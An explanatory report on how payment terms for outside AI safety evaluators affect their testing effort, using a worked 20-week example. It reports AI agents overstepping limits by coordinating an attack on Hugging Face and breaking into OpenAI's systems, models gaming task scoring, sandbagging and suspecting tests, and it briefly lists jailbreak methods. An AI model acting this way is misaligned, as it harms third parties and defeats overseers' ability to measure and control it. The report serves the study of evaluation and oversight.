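# How contract form shapes effort in outsourced AI safety evaluations

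## What is an outsourced AI safety evaluation, and how can one be paid for?

An outsourced AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the safety work around it, by a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the company that built the model. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or planning laboratory work with pathogens, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities. AI companies use the results to help decide whether and how to release a model, and governments use them to help check whether companies obey the law.

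Someone has to pay for the scarce specialists and large amount of computing that an outsourced AI safety evaluation needs. The payment terms determine what the evaluator gains or loses by adding testing effort, meaning the skilled time, care and computing that go into finding flaws. Most of the vocabulary for contract types comes from government purchasing, where defence ministries and space agencies have bought hard-to-specify work for decades.

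### What the buyer gets

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. OpenAI treats red-teaming as a separate activity. Incident investigations have since become another form of outside work.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test what a model can do. For GPT-5, outside teams tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive or evade its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and carry out offensive hacking. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model, and those working on hacking and biology tested it with and without its safety mitigations. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading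 it helps expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

A capability test of this kind gives a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that fails a task may pass it with a better prompt, an extra software tool, more computing power or a hundred more attempts. Elicitation means using such methods to draw out the most a model can do, and it has no natural stopping point. Two teams can run the same test on the same model and honestly report different abilities because one of them did more elicitation.

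Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail, is also open-ended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists some of the techniques in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): "jailbreak" prompts that get round a model's safety training, long conversations that gradually weaken its refusals, and rewordings of requests that the model would refuse if a user made them directly. The Forum warns that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss a new line of attack.

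The scope of expert probing is easier to limit. OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to test their own biology scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, harmful or not. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The buyer gets structured judgements and can at least count the experts who took part and the hours each spent.

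A methodology review leaves most of the testing to the AI company. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations had the infrastructure to repeat the exercise, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. A review like this can show that a test measures the wrong thing, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. To catch those, the buyer needs a replication, in which outsiders rerun some or all of the company's tests.

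An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to message one another and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the effort this took. The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps in it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to review, and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. METR took no payment,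 but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A sensible price for this job would have been hard to set at the start.

The newest arrangement mixes several of these activities. An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company for a period, with close to an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working this way at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for a remit covering the AI systems themselves, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and oversight practices. With a remit this wide, the buyer is paying for skilled evaluators' time more than for a defined product.

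### Who buys, and who relies on the result

AI companies are the most visible buyers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Governments also buy evaluation work. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, put out a tender worth €9,080,000 for help in monitoring compliance. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the office split the money into six lots, five of them for particular risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. A group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of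 work under the award, covering risk models, evaluation tools, red-teaming and regular briefings. SecureBio, a member of the group, already had a contract for biological threat evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Some purchases are far smaller. A notice on the British procurement site Find a Tender records offers of about £64,000 for a commissioned review of the risk assessment methods of AISI, the UK government's own AI testing body.

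Most people who depend on an evaluation are not parties to its contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers as groups that need a reliable way to check whether a company's promised safeguards exist. Regulators may act on a report, and the public lives with the consequences if it is wrong. These groups cannot ask the evaluator to do more work, but the buyer can if it knows there is a reason to.

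### The contract forms

The rest of this report uses one example. A buyer commissions an evaluation that both sides expect to take 20 person-weeks. Each person-week costs the evaluator $10,000, so the planned cost is $200,000, and a $40,000 profit brings the price to $240,000. If the evaluator stops after 8 person-weeks without telling the buyer and hands in a report anyway, it has spent $80,000, which is $120,000 less than planned. The contract determines who keeps that $120,000. It also determines who pays the extra cost if the job runs over, say to 26 person-weeks and $260,000.

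Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US federal purchasing rules recently rewritten as the *FAR Overhaul*, precisely defines most of the possible contract forms. Private companies do not have to follow these rules, and European governments have their own, but the forms are widely used.

Under a fixed-price contract, the evaluator gets the agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it bears any overrun and keeps any saving. In the example, the evaluator that cuts the work short still collects $240,000, so its profit rises from $40,000 to $160,000. Had the work taken 26 weeks, it would have lost $20,000. The previous wording of the US rules, in *Subpart 16.2*, said this form places "maximum risk" on the contractor and gives it the maximum incentive to control costs. The current version recommends the form where the buyer can specify the work clearly and establish a fair price at the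 outset. In April 2026, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* made fixed price the default for US agencies and required a written justification for anything else. Large exceptions also need the agency head's approval, unless they are research and development contracts.

A lesser-known variant, the fixed-price, level-of-effort contract, suits evaluation fairly well in theory. The buyer pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of work over a stated period, on a task that can't be defined precisely in advance. The *FAR Overhaul* describes the usual product as a report, with payment based on effort rather than results. An evaluator that worked only 8 of the agreed 20 weeks would therefore breach the contract, whereas an ordinary fixed-price contract would not penalize it for delivering the same report early. How well this protects the buyer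 depends on how well the buyer can verify the weeks worked.

Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the buyer repays the evaluator's allowed costs and adds a fee that does not change with those costs. An evaluator that stops at 8 weeks recovers its $80,000 and collects its $40,000 fee, the same profit it would have made on the full job. The buyer keeps the $120,000 that was not spent, but also bears the cost of an overrun, so at 26 weeks the bill is $300,000. The contract normally sets a ceiling, which the evaluator may exceed only at its own risk unless the buyer agrees to raise it. The example assumes what US rules call the completion form, where the fee is due on delivery of an end product such as a final report. Under the alternative, the term form, the evaluator owes a set level of work for a set time and would risk its fee by cutting the work short. US law forbids cost-plus contracts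 in which the fee is a percentage of the costs, because the contractor would then earn more by spending more.

Time-and-materials contracts come close to that. The buyer pays an agreed hourly rate that includes profit, and repays materials at cost. Computing charges count as materials, so the buyer also repays those when an evaluator runs a model through thousands more attempts. In the example, treating the whole cost as labour, the rate would be $12,000 a week. An evaluator that stops at 8 weeks and bills honestly makes a profit of $16,000 instead of $40,000. One that works for 26 weeks makes $52,000, if the ceiling price allows it. The buyer pays for any overrun up to that ceiling and keeps any saving. This gives the evaluator a reason to keep working, but also a reason to bill for unnecessary hours, so the US rules tell agencies to monitor how a contractor works under this form.

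Incentive contracts sit between fixed price and cost-plus. The two sides agree a target cost and a target profit, and then split any saving or overrun by a formula:

profit = target profit + cost share × (target cost − actual cost)

The cost share is the part of each extra dollar of cost that the evaluator bears. With a cost share of one half, an evaluator that saves $120,000 keeps $60,000 of it, for a total profit of $100,000, and the buyer's bill falls to $180,000. An overrun of $60,000 reduces the evaluator's profit by $30,000. The same formula covers two of the earlier contracts, since a fixed price has a cost share of 1 and cost-plus with a fixed fee has a cost share of 0. Real incentive contracts also limit how far costs are shared. The fixed-price version has a ceiling, and the contractor bears all costs above it. The cost-plus version has a minimum and a maximum fee, so the buyer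 bears any further overrun once the fee reaches its minimum and keeps any further saving once the fee reaches its maximum.

| Contract | Evaluator's profit if it works 8 weeks | 20 weeks, as planned | 26 weeks | Who bears an overrun | Who keeps a saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $160,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Incentive, equal split | $100,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | Both, half each | Both, half each |
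| Cost-plus, fixed fee | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Buyer, up to any ceiling | Buyer |
| Time-and-materials | $16,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 | Buyer, up to the ceiling | Buyer |

Award fees and bounties do not fit into the table, because they make the evaluator's income depend on something besides cost. An award fee is a payment whose size the buyer sets after judging the work. Agencies can use one when the task is too complex or uncertain for objective targets. Under US rules, the government alone decides the fee, and a contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory gets none. Most often the buyer pays the fee in addition to reimbursing costs, so the buyer bears any overruns and keeps any savings. If the $40,000 in the example were such a fee, the evaluator would gain nothing by stopping at 8 weeks and could lose up to $40,000, but only if the buyer noticed that the work was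 inadequate. A buyer can also add an award fee to a fixed price, but then the evaluator still keeps the $120,000 and risks only the extra fee.

A bounty pays only for a valid finding. A searcher that works carefully for 20 weeks and finds no flaw earns nothing, and it can't collect $240,000 for a thin report. The searcher bears every cost, including any overrun, and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If it stops after 8 weeks, it saves the cost of the other 12 but gives up any flaws it would have found in that time.

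### What the buyer can see

These sums cover only the cost side of the decision. They leave out the evaluator's conscience and reputation, the chance of being caught, and the flaws that another 12 weeks of work might have found. Contract form matters mainly because the buyer receives only a report and an invoice and can't observe testing effort directly. If it could, it could refuse to pay for 20 weeks of testing when it got only 8.

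Under a fixed price, the invoice is the same whether the evaluator worked for 8 weeks or 20. Contracts that repay costs or hours at least show the buyer how much time the evaluator charged for, but a week of inventive attacks costs about as much as a week of running old prompts through a new model. The buyer also has no accepted standard for judging the work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the field lacks technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, which makes results hard to compare. Effort is hardest to judge when the evaluator reports no serious flaw, because the model may have had none or the evaluator may have stopped a week too early to find one.

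Outside readers see even less. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published make both the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, and publication requires OpenAI's written approval. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Such secrecy may be justified, but a regulator or journalist with only the public version can hardly judge how thorough the work was. If an evaluator has missed a flaw, the buyer may learn of it only after release, when somebody else finds it.

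## How are outside AI evaluators paid today?

AI companies, governments and charitable donors all pay for outside evaluation. Their published payment rules mostly address the risk that an evaluator might earn more for a favourable result. Hardly any address the risk that an evaluator might earn more by doing less work, and it is hard to tell how serious that risk is because most of the relevant contracts are confidential.

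### What companies offer and what evaluators accept

OpenAI offers its outside assessors money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It promises that payment will never depend on an assessment's results. A lump sum and an hourly rate would both satisfy this policy, since neither ties pay to what the evaluator finds. But an evaluator that quietly stopped early would keep its full fee for less work under a lump sum, and would lose pay under an hourly rate.

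METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and relies mainly on donations. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AISI. It cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. However, AI companies give METR a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

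An evaluator that refuses a fee still has to pay its staff, so stopping early would free their time for other projects, much as it would save money under a fixed price. METR is a nonprofit with no owners who would profit, and its donors presumably want it to find things, so the temptation to stop early is probably weaker than it would be for a firm. If the AI company provides as much model use as the evaluator needs, computing costs give the evaluator no reason to run fewer tests, unless it can save the allowance for something else.

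Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the opposite policy. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks its clients to pay fair market value. It wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries and thinks evaluators should charge at least until the field develops other ways of funding their work. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and outside its evaluation contracts it takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation. Apollo could charge fair market value by the day or by the project, so the price alone doesn't show which form its contracts take.

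### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of the resources an outside assessment uses. The investigators agreed its terms with OpenAI on July 29. According to METR, OpenAI chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the other one, about whether the hacking benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour.

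Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. They also did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. Evaluators working within limits like these may not answer the question a regulator cares about most, however hard they work.

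The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct some basic misunderstandings. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work. To check how complete their data was, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

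If METR had sold this work for a fixed price based on two days, it would have had to do the other four at its own expense, renegotiate, or hand in the weaker report. Instead, METR covered the staff cost of the extra days and OpenAI covered the computing cost, which was probably far larger. Three people working for six days is 18 person-days, or about $36,000 at the $10,000 a week assumed in the 20-week example. Model use came to roughly $400,000, about eleven times as much, although the staff figure leaves out any work the investigators did away from OpenAI's offices. In jobs like this one, effort may depend more on who pays for computing than on who pays for staff.

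OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It initially limited them to 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. At METR's request, it raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. Safety filters against hacking also hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. An evaluator with a generous budget can still do shallow work if the company is slow to remove such obstacles.

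Much of the computing went to the AI agents that read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand but often had to trust it, and they expect they missed other errors. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but could not have finished in the time available. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

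A computing bill is a poor measure of testing effort. A buyer that reimburses all model use may be paying for a thousand pages of output that nobody has properly read. The hours that skilled people spend checking that output are harder to see on an invoice, and an evaluator under pressure to save money could cut them without shortening the report.

These details are public because OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR also disclosed that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in again. It says this pressure affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands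 by its conclusions. No fee was involved, so a ban on paying for favourable findings would not have removed the pressure.

### What the new rules on independence cover

The AI Evaluator Forum letter, published on September 18, 2026, is meant to limit the pressure that both payment and access put on evaluators. Under its minimum conditions, an organisation that embeds evaluators in an AI company would accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The company could not own or govern the organisation, and the two could have no other significant business together. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including through funding arrangements that make them confident they will stay funded after an unflattering report.

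That last condition goes further than the policies of OpenAI and Apollo. A company can pay the agreed fee in full, whatever the evaluator finds, and hire somebody else next time. The signatories do not prescribe a way to prevent this. A multi-year contract would help, because one unwelcome report would not immediately cost the evaluator its income. But it would also let an evaluator that had become careless keep its income for longer, unless the buyer had another way to check the work.

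They also ask for openness about each evaluation's terms, methods, findings and access. If AI companies agreed, and "terms" included the payment clauses, outsiders could at least learn which evaluators keep the money they don't spend on an evaluation.

California has written the ban on contingent pay into law, but only for evaluators that want official recognition. The state enacted two related laws in September 2026. The final text of one, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. One criterion allows them to accept reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but not terms that make payment or its amount depend on the results. Designated organisations must also report each year on funding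 changes that bear on their independence.

This wording would stop a designated organisation from doing an assessment for a bounty. An award fee, such as extra pay for thorough testing, is harder to classify. It does not pay for a result, but it comes close if the buyer judges thoroughness by the number of flaws in the report. Fixed-price, cost-plus and time-and-materials contracts all seem to comply. An evaluator on a fixed-price contract could meet California's pay criterion and still keep whatever it saved by cutting its testing short.

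The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a narrower kind of work. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A test of what a model can do apparently falls outside this definition unless it is part of such an audit. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one. They may not review their own work, and individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 does not expressly ban pay that depends on results, though its general independence rule might cover it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

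Two of AB 1405's requirements relate directly to testing effort. The auditor must list in its report anything within the agreed scope that it did not assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access. It must also keep the documents supporting its results for at least ten years, so an investigator could later check what it did.

The reporting duty is more useful when the parties define the scope specifically. If the scope lists 40 tests and the auditor runs 15, the report has to disclose the other 25. If the scope only requires the auditor to examine the controls against misuse, the auditor has arguably covered everything whether it spends 8 weeks or 20. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited, so outsiders may not learn about the gaps.

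Neither California law requires companies to hire an auditor, and outside testing remains optional, as CIO Dive noted when Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. SB 813 does give companies a modest reason to hire one, because an audit carried out to a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. Illinois has gone further. From January 2028, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That will add buyers who may mainly want to satisfy the law and may not mind much if the auditor stops early.

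### How governments buy

Britain publishes notices of many of its purchases. Much of what AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has bought is testing tools and background analysis. It gave a company called Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract, lasting about five months from October 2024, to administer a fund that would pay outsiders to build tests of dangerous capabilities (AISI, 2025). Contracts Finder (2025), a British government site, lists a £545,000 contract for "capture the flag" evaluations, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. AISI (2025) also sought a supplier to help develop its chemistry and biology evaluations. AISI (2024) valued studies of how attackers might get round AI systems' defences at between £298,000 and £900,000.

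A test suite is easier to check than a clean report, in which the evaluator reports no serious flaw. AISI can run the suite on several models, see whether it works and look for scoring mistakes. A supplier can still cut corners, for example by writing many near-identical tasks, but the buyer can inspect the tasks directly.

AISI also buys research and testing from outside teams. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million award to Rethink Priorities UK, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. These weights favour a strong proposal over a cheap one, but they apply only to the bid. The notice does not give the payment terms, which determine whether the supplier gains by assigning its best people to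 other work once the contract starts.

DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* describes a contract that the department awarded to Turing Innovations without competition in March 2024, because it considered that, for technical reasons, no one else could do the work. The two sides later changed the contract and its value reached £160,750, which took it over the threshold for a further public notice. The department does not give the reason for the change or the form of payment. A buyer with only one possible supplier cannot compare bids to judge what the work should cost, and it cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere if it suspects a lack of effort.

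Offers for the commissioned review of AISI's own risk assessment methods ranged only from £63,542.92 to £64,000, according to Find a Tender. Bidders who had each estimated the work for themselves would probably have differed by more, so they may have known the budget and priced up to it. If so, the budget determined the amount of work, and a bidder could compete by promising more testing for the same sum. The buyer would then need a way to check whether it got the extra testing.

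One British order discloses part of its payment terms. In December 2024 DSIT hired Faculty Science, a private company, to do work for AISI. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) provides for monthly payment based on a rate card, over an initial three months that DSIT could extend by another three. DSIT blacked out the sums and the task description, so it is unclear whether the work involved testing models. Rate cards usually list daily prices for different grades of staff. If this one does, the order is close to a time-and-materials contract for labour, and Faculty earns more by working more days. Weekly progress reports and meetings let DSIT ask what those days have produced.

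The order treats computing differently. Faculty pays for it up to a set limit, and DSIT repays everything above that. If the limit were $50,000, a supplier that stopped at $20,000 of computing would save $30,000, as it would under a fixed price. A supplier that had already spent $50,000 could run more tests at no cost to itself. The financial pressure to skimp is therefore strongest in small and medium-sized jobs and disappears in jobs that need a lot of computing. DSIT has redacted the limit, so outsiders can't tell which of these applied to Faculty. But the order shows that a single contract can reward extra labour and penalise extra computing, so the name of a contract type may reveal little about how an evaluator will behave.

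The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives values for three of the six lots in the European AI Office's €9.08 million tender: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. The FAR.AI group that won the first of these has at least six members, including the research organisations SaferAI and GovAI, according to SecureBio.

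If the winning price was close to the tender value, the group has about €600,000 a year for everything it must deliver. That would buy two or three evaluations the size of the 20-week example, with nothing left for threat models or benchmarks. A contract like this can fund methods and advice for the AI Office, but not a deep search of every new model. When several deliverables share one budget, the members also have to decide how much to spend on testing, and the AI Office will notice a missing benchmark more easily than a shallow assessment.

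### What nobody can compare yet

Governments often keep suppliers' pricing details confidential. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), an order for RAND Europe to monitor AI risks in critical national infrastructure, classes the technical bid and the cost breakdown as commercially sensitive for the length of the contract. Suppliers understandably want this, since a rival could use the figures to underbid them. But these are also the documents a reader would check to learn how many days of work the supplier had promised, and at what price.

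Too few pricing forms are public for anyone to test yet whether evaluators in this market work harder under one form than another. A contract's total value does not help much, because £500,000 might be a lump sum or a ceiling on daily charges that the supplier never reached. Comparing METR's reports with Apollo's would not isolate the effect of funding either. The two organisations choose their own projects and negotiate their own access, and one may report more flaws only because it was given a worse model to test.

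## Why might a fixed price lead to less testing without the buyer noticing?

Under a fixed price, the evaluator keeps any money it doesn't spend on testing, and the work that is easiest to skip is barely visible in a report.

### What an evaluator can leave out

An evaluator usually saves the most by cutting back on elicitation. It can give the model standard tools and a modest computing budget, record the results, and stop. It can also run each task once instead of five times, assign the work to junior staff, skim the transcripts, or leave odd results unexplained. None of this makes the report shorter or untrue. "The model solved 3 of the 40 tasks" is accurate whether the evaluator spent a day or a month on them.

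In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much a larger computing budget can change a result. They gave six leading models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose by a similar amount when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Letting models submit more than one answer, with credit if any was right, added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. This generous scoring suits a test of hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt worked, better than a test of medical advice.

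Extra spending sometimes made little difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added about as little. A fixed-price evaluator that skipped this extra work would be saving money sensibly, but somebody had to pay for the long runs to learn this. On one set of hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

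McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do. An evaluator could therefore reuse an old procedure, describe it accurately, and still produce a weaker test than before.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to report how they elicited a result, including the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry), and to state the number of tokens and attempts, the time and the cost. It cites an AISI test on a simulated computer network, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", and wants reports to call a score a lower limit when performance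 is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was in the AISI test.

The playbook sets one minimum requirement that a buyer could easily write into a contract. OpenAI asks anyone testing the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use the models through it. A buyer can check whether an evaluator ran that baseline, but would find it much harder to check whether the evaluator then looked hard for a better setup.

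A simpler way to reduce testing is to cut repeat runs. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail a single run 80% of the time, but will fail all five of five runs only 33% of the time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of how eight models perform at different reasoning settings, ran each of its longer, multi-step tasks once per setting "due to budget constraints". It disclosed this and used four runs on one benchmark to estimate the resulting uncertainty. A commercial evaluator under the same constraint might not tell the buyer that it ran each task only once.

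Reading transcripts takes skilled people a long time, and it can change a conclusion in either direction. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. According to OpenAI, the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring. In Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, the scores were almost perfect, which suggested that the model was not hiding its abilities. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. A buyer that received only the scores would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

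Following up an odd result can also show that an apparent inability was only a temporary fault. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an AI agent trying to publish an iPhone app got stuck because it had lost track of the developer account login details it had received earlier. After the researchers prompted it, it recovered on its own. An evaluator in a hurry could have recorded that the agent was unable to log in.

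Outside readers can rarely tell how much work went into a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. A paying buyer can demand more detail than these public records contain, but it has to know which details to ask for.

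### What a buyer can infer from a clean report

The 20-week example shows how little a buyer can learn from the findings alone. Suppose that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that the detection rate after *w* weeks of testing is

detection rate = 1 − exp(−*w*/10)

Each week therefore gives the evaluator roughly a 10% chance of finding the flaw, if it exists and hasn't been found yet. If the evaluator also never reports a flaw that isn't real, the chance of a clean report is 1 − 0.2 × detection rate.

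| | Evaluator stops at 8 weeks | Evaluator works 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 55% | 86% |
| Chance of a clean report | 89% | 83% |
| Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report | 10% | 3% |

Stopping early triples the risk that remains after a clean report, but makes a clean report only 6 percentage points more likely. If a buyer initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to have worked for 8 weeks or 20, one clean report should raise its estimate of the probability of early stopping from 50% to 52%. Ten clean reports in a row would be stronger evidence, but still weak, because they would occur 31% of the time if the evaluator always stopped at 8 weeks and 15% of the time if it always worked the full 20.

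A researcher would need about 480 evaluations in each group to tell the two rates of clean reports apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At $240,000 each, the full-length group alone would cost about $115 million. A buyer that commissioned ten evaluations a year from each of two evaluators would need 48 years to collect that many.

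Missed flaws that appear after release would be of limited help in detecting reduced testing. In the example, the evaluator misses a flaw in 9% of all evaluations if it stops at 8 weeks and in 2.7% if it works for 20. Even if every missed flaw eventually came to light, a researcher would need about 215 evaluations in each group to tell these rates apart. The number is this high mainly because most models in the example have no serious flaw. If every model had one, about 30 evaluations in each group would be enough.

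The exact figures depend on the made-up detection curve. The last 12 weeks add less than the table shows if some flaws are obvious and the rest almost impossible to find, and more if the evaluator spends the first month setting up its tools.

### When the evaluator stops

An evaluator that can stop early without the buyer noticing doesn't necessarily do so. Another week of testing might uncover a serious flaw, which could bring the evaluator extra pay, future work or the satisfaction of having prevented harm. The week also costs $10,000, of which the evaluator bears only its cost share. If it weighs the two, it will keep adding weeks until

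marginal gain from another week = cost share × weekly cost

Suppose all these benefits together make finding a serious flaw worth $1.1 million to the evaluator. One model in five has such a flaw, and a week of testing finds it about a tenth of the time, so the first week has about a 2% chance of finding one and is worth about $22,000. Later weeks are worth less because the evaluator has probably already found any flaw it can find. Week 8 is worth about $10,000, and week 15 about $5,000.

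| Cost share | Evaluator stops when another week is worth | Weeks worked | Detection rate | Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed price) | $10,000 | 8 | 55% | 10% |
| One half (equal split) | $5,000 | 15 | 78% | 5% |
| 0 (cost-plus, fixed fee) | Nothing | 20, or more if the buyer allows it | 86% or more | 3% or less |

With a cost share of 1, the evaluator pays the full cost of each week, so it stops at week 8. With a cost share of one half, each week costs it $5,000, and it works nearly twice as long. With a cost share of 0, extra weeks cost it nothing. It would still value another week at about $3,000 at week 20, so it continues until it reaches the planned end or the buyer's ceiling.

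Even then, a busy evaluator has some reason to finish. If its staff could earn a $2,000 weekly profit on another client's project, it would want to move them after about 24 weeks, which in this example is late enough that the planned testing isn't cut short. Under the time-and-materials contract at $12,000 a week, the evaluator makes a $2,000 profit on each week it bills, so its cost share is in effect minus one fifth. It would want to continue even after it no longer expected to find anything.

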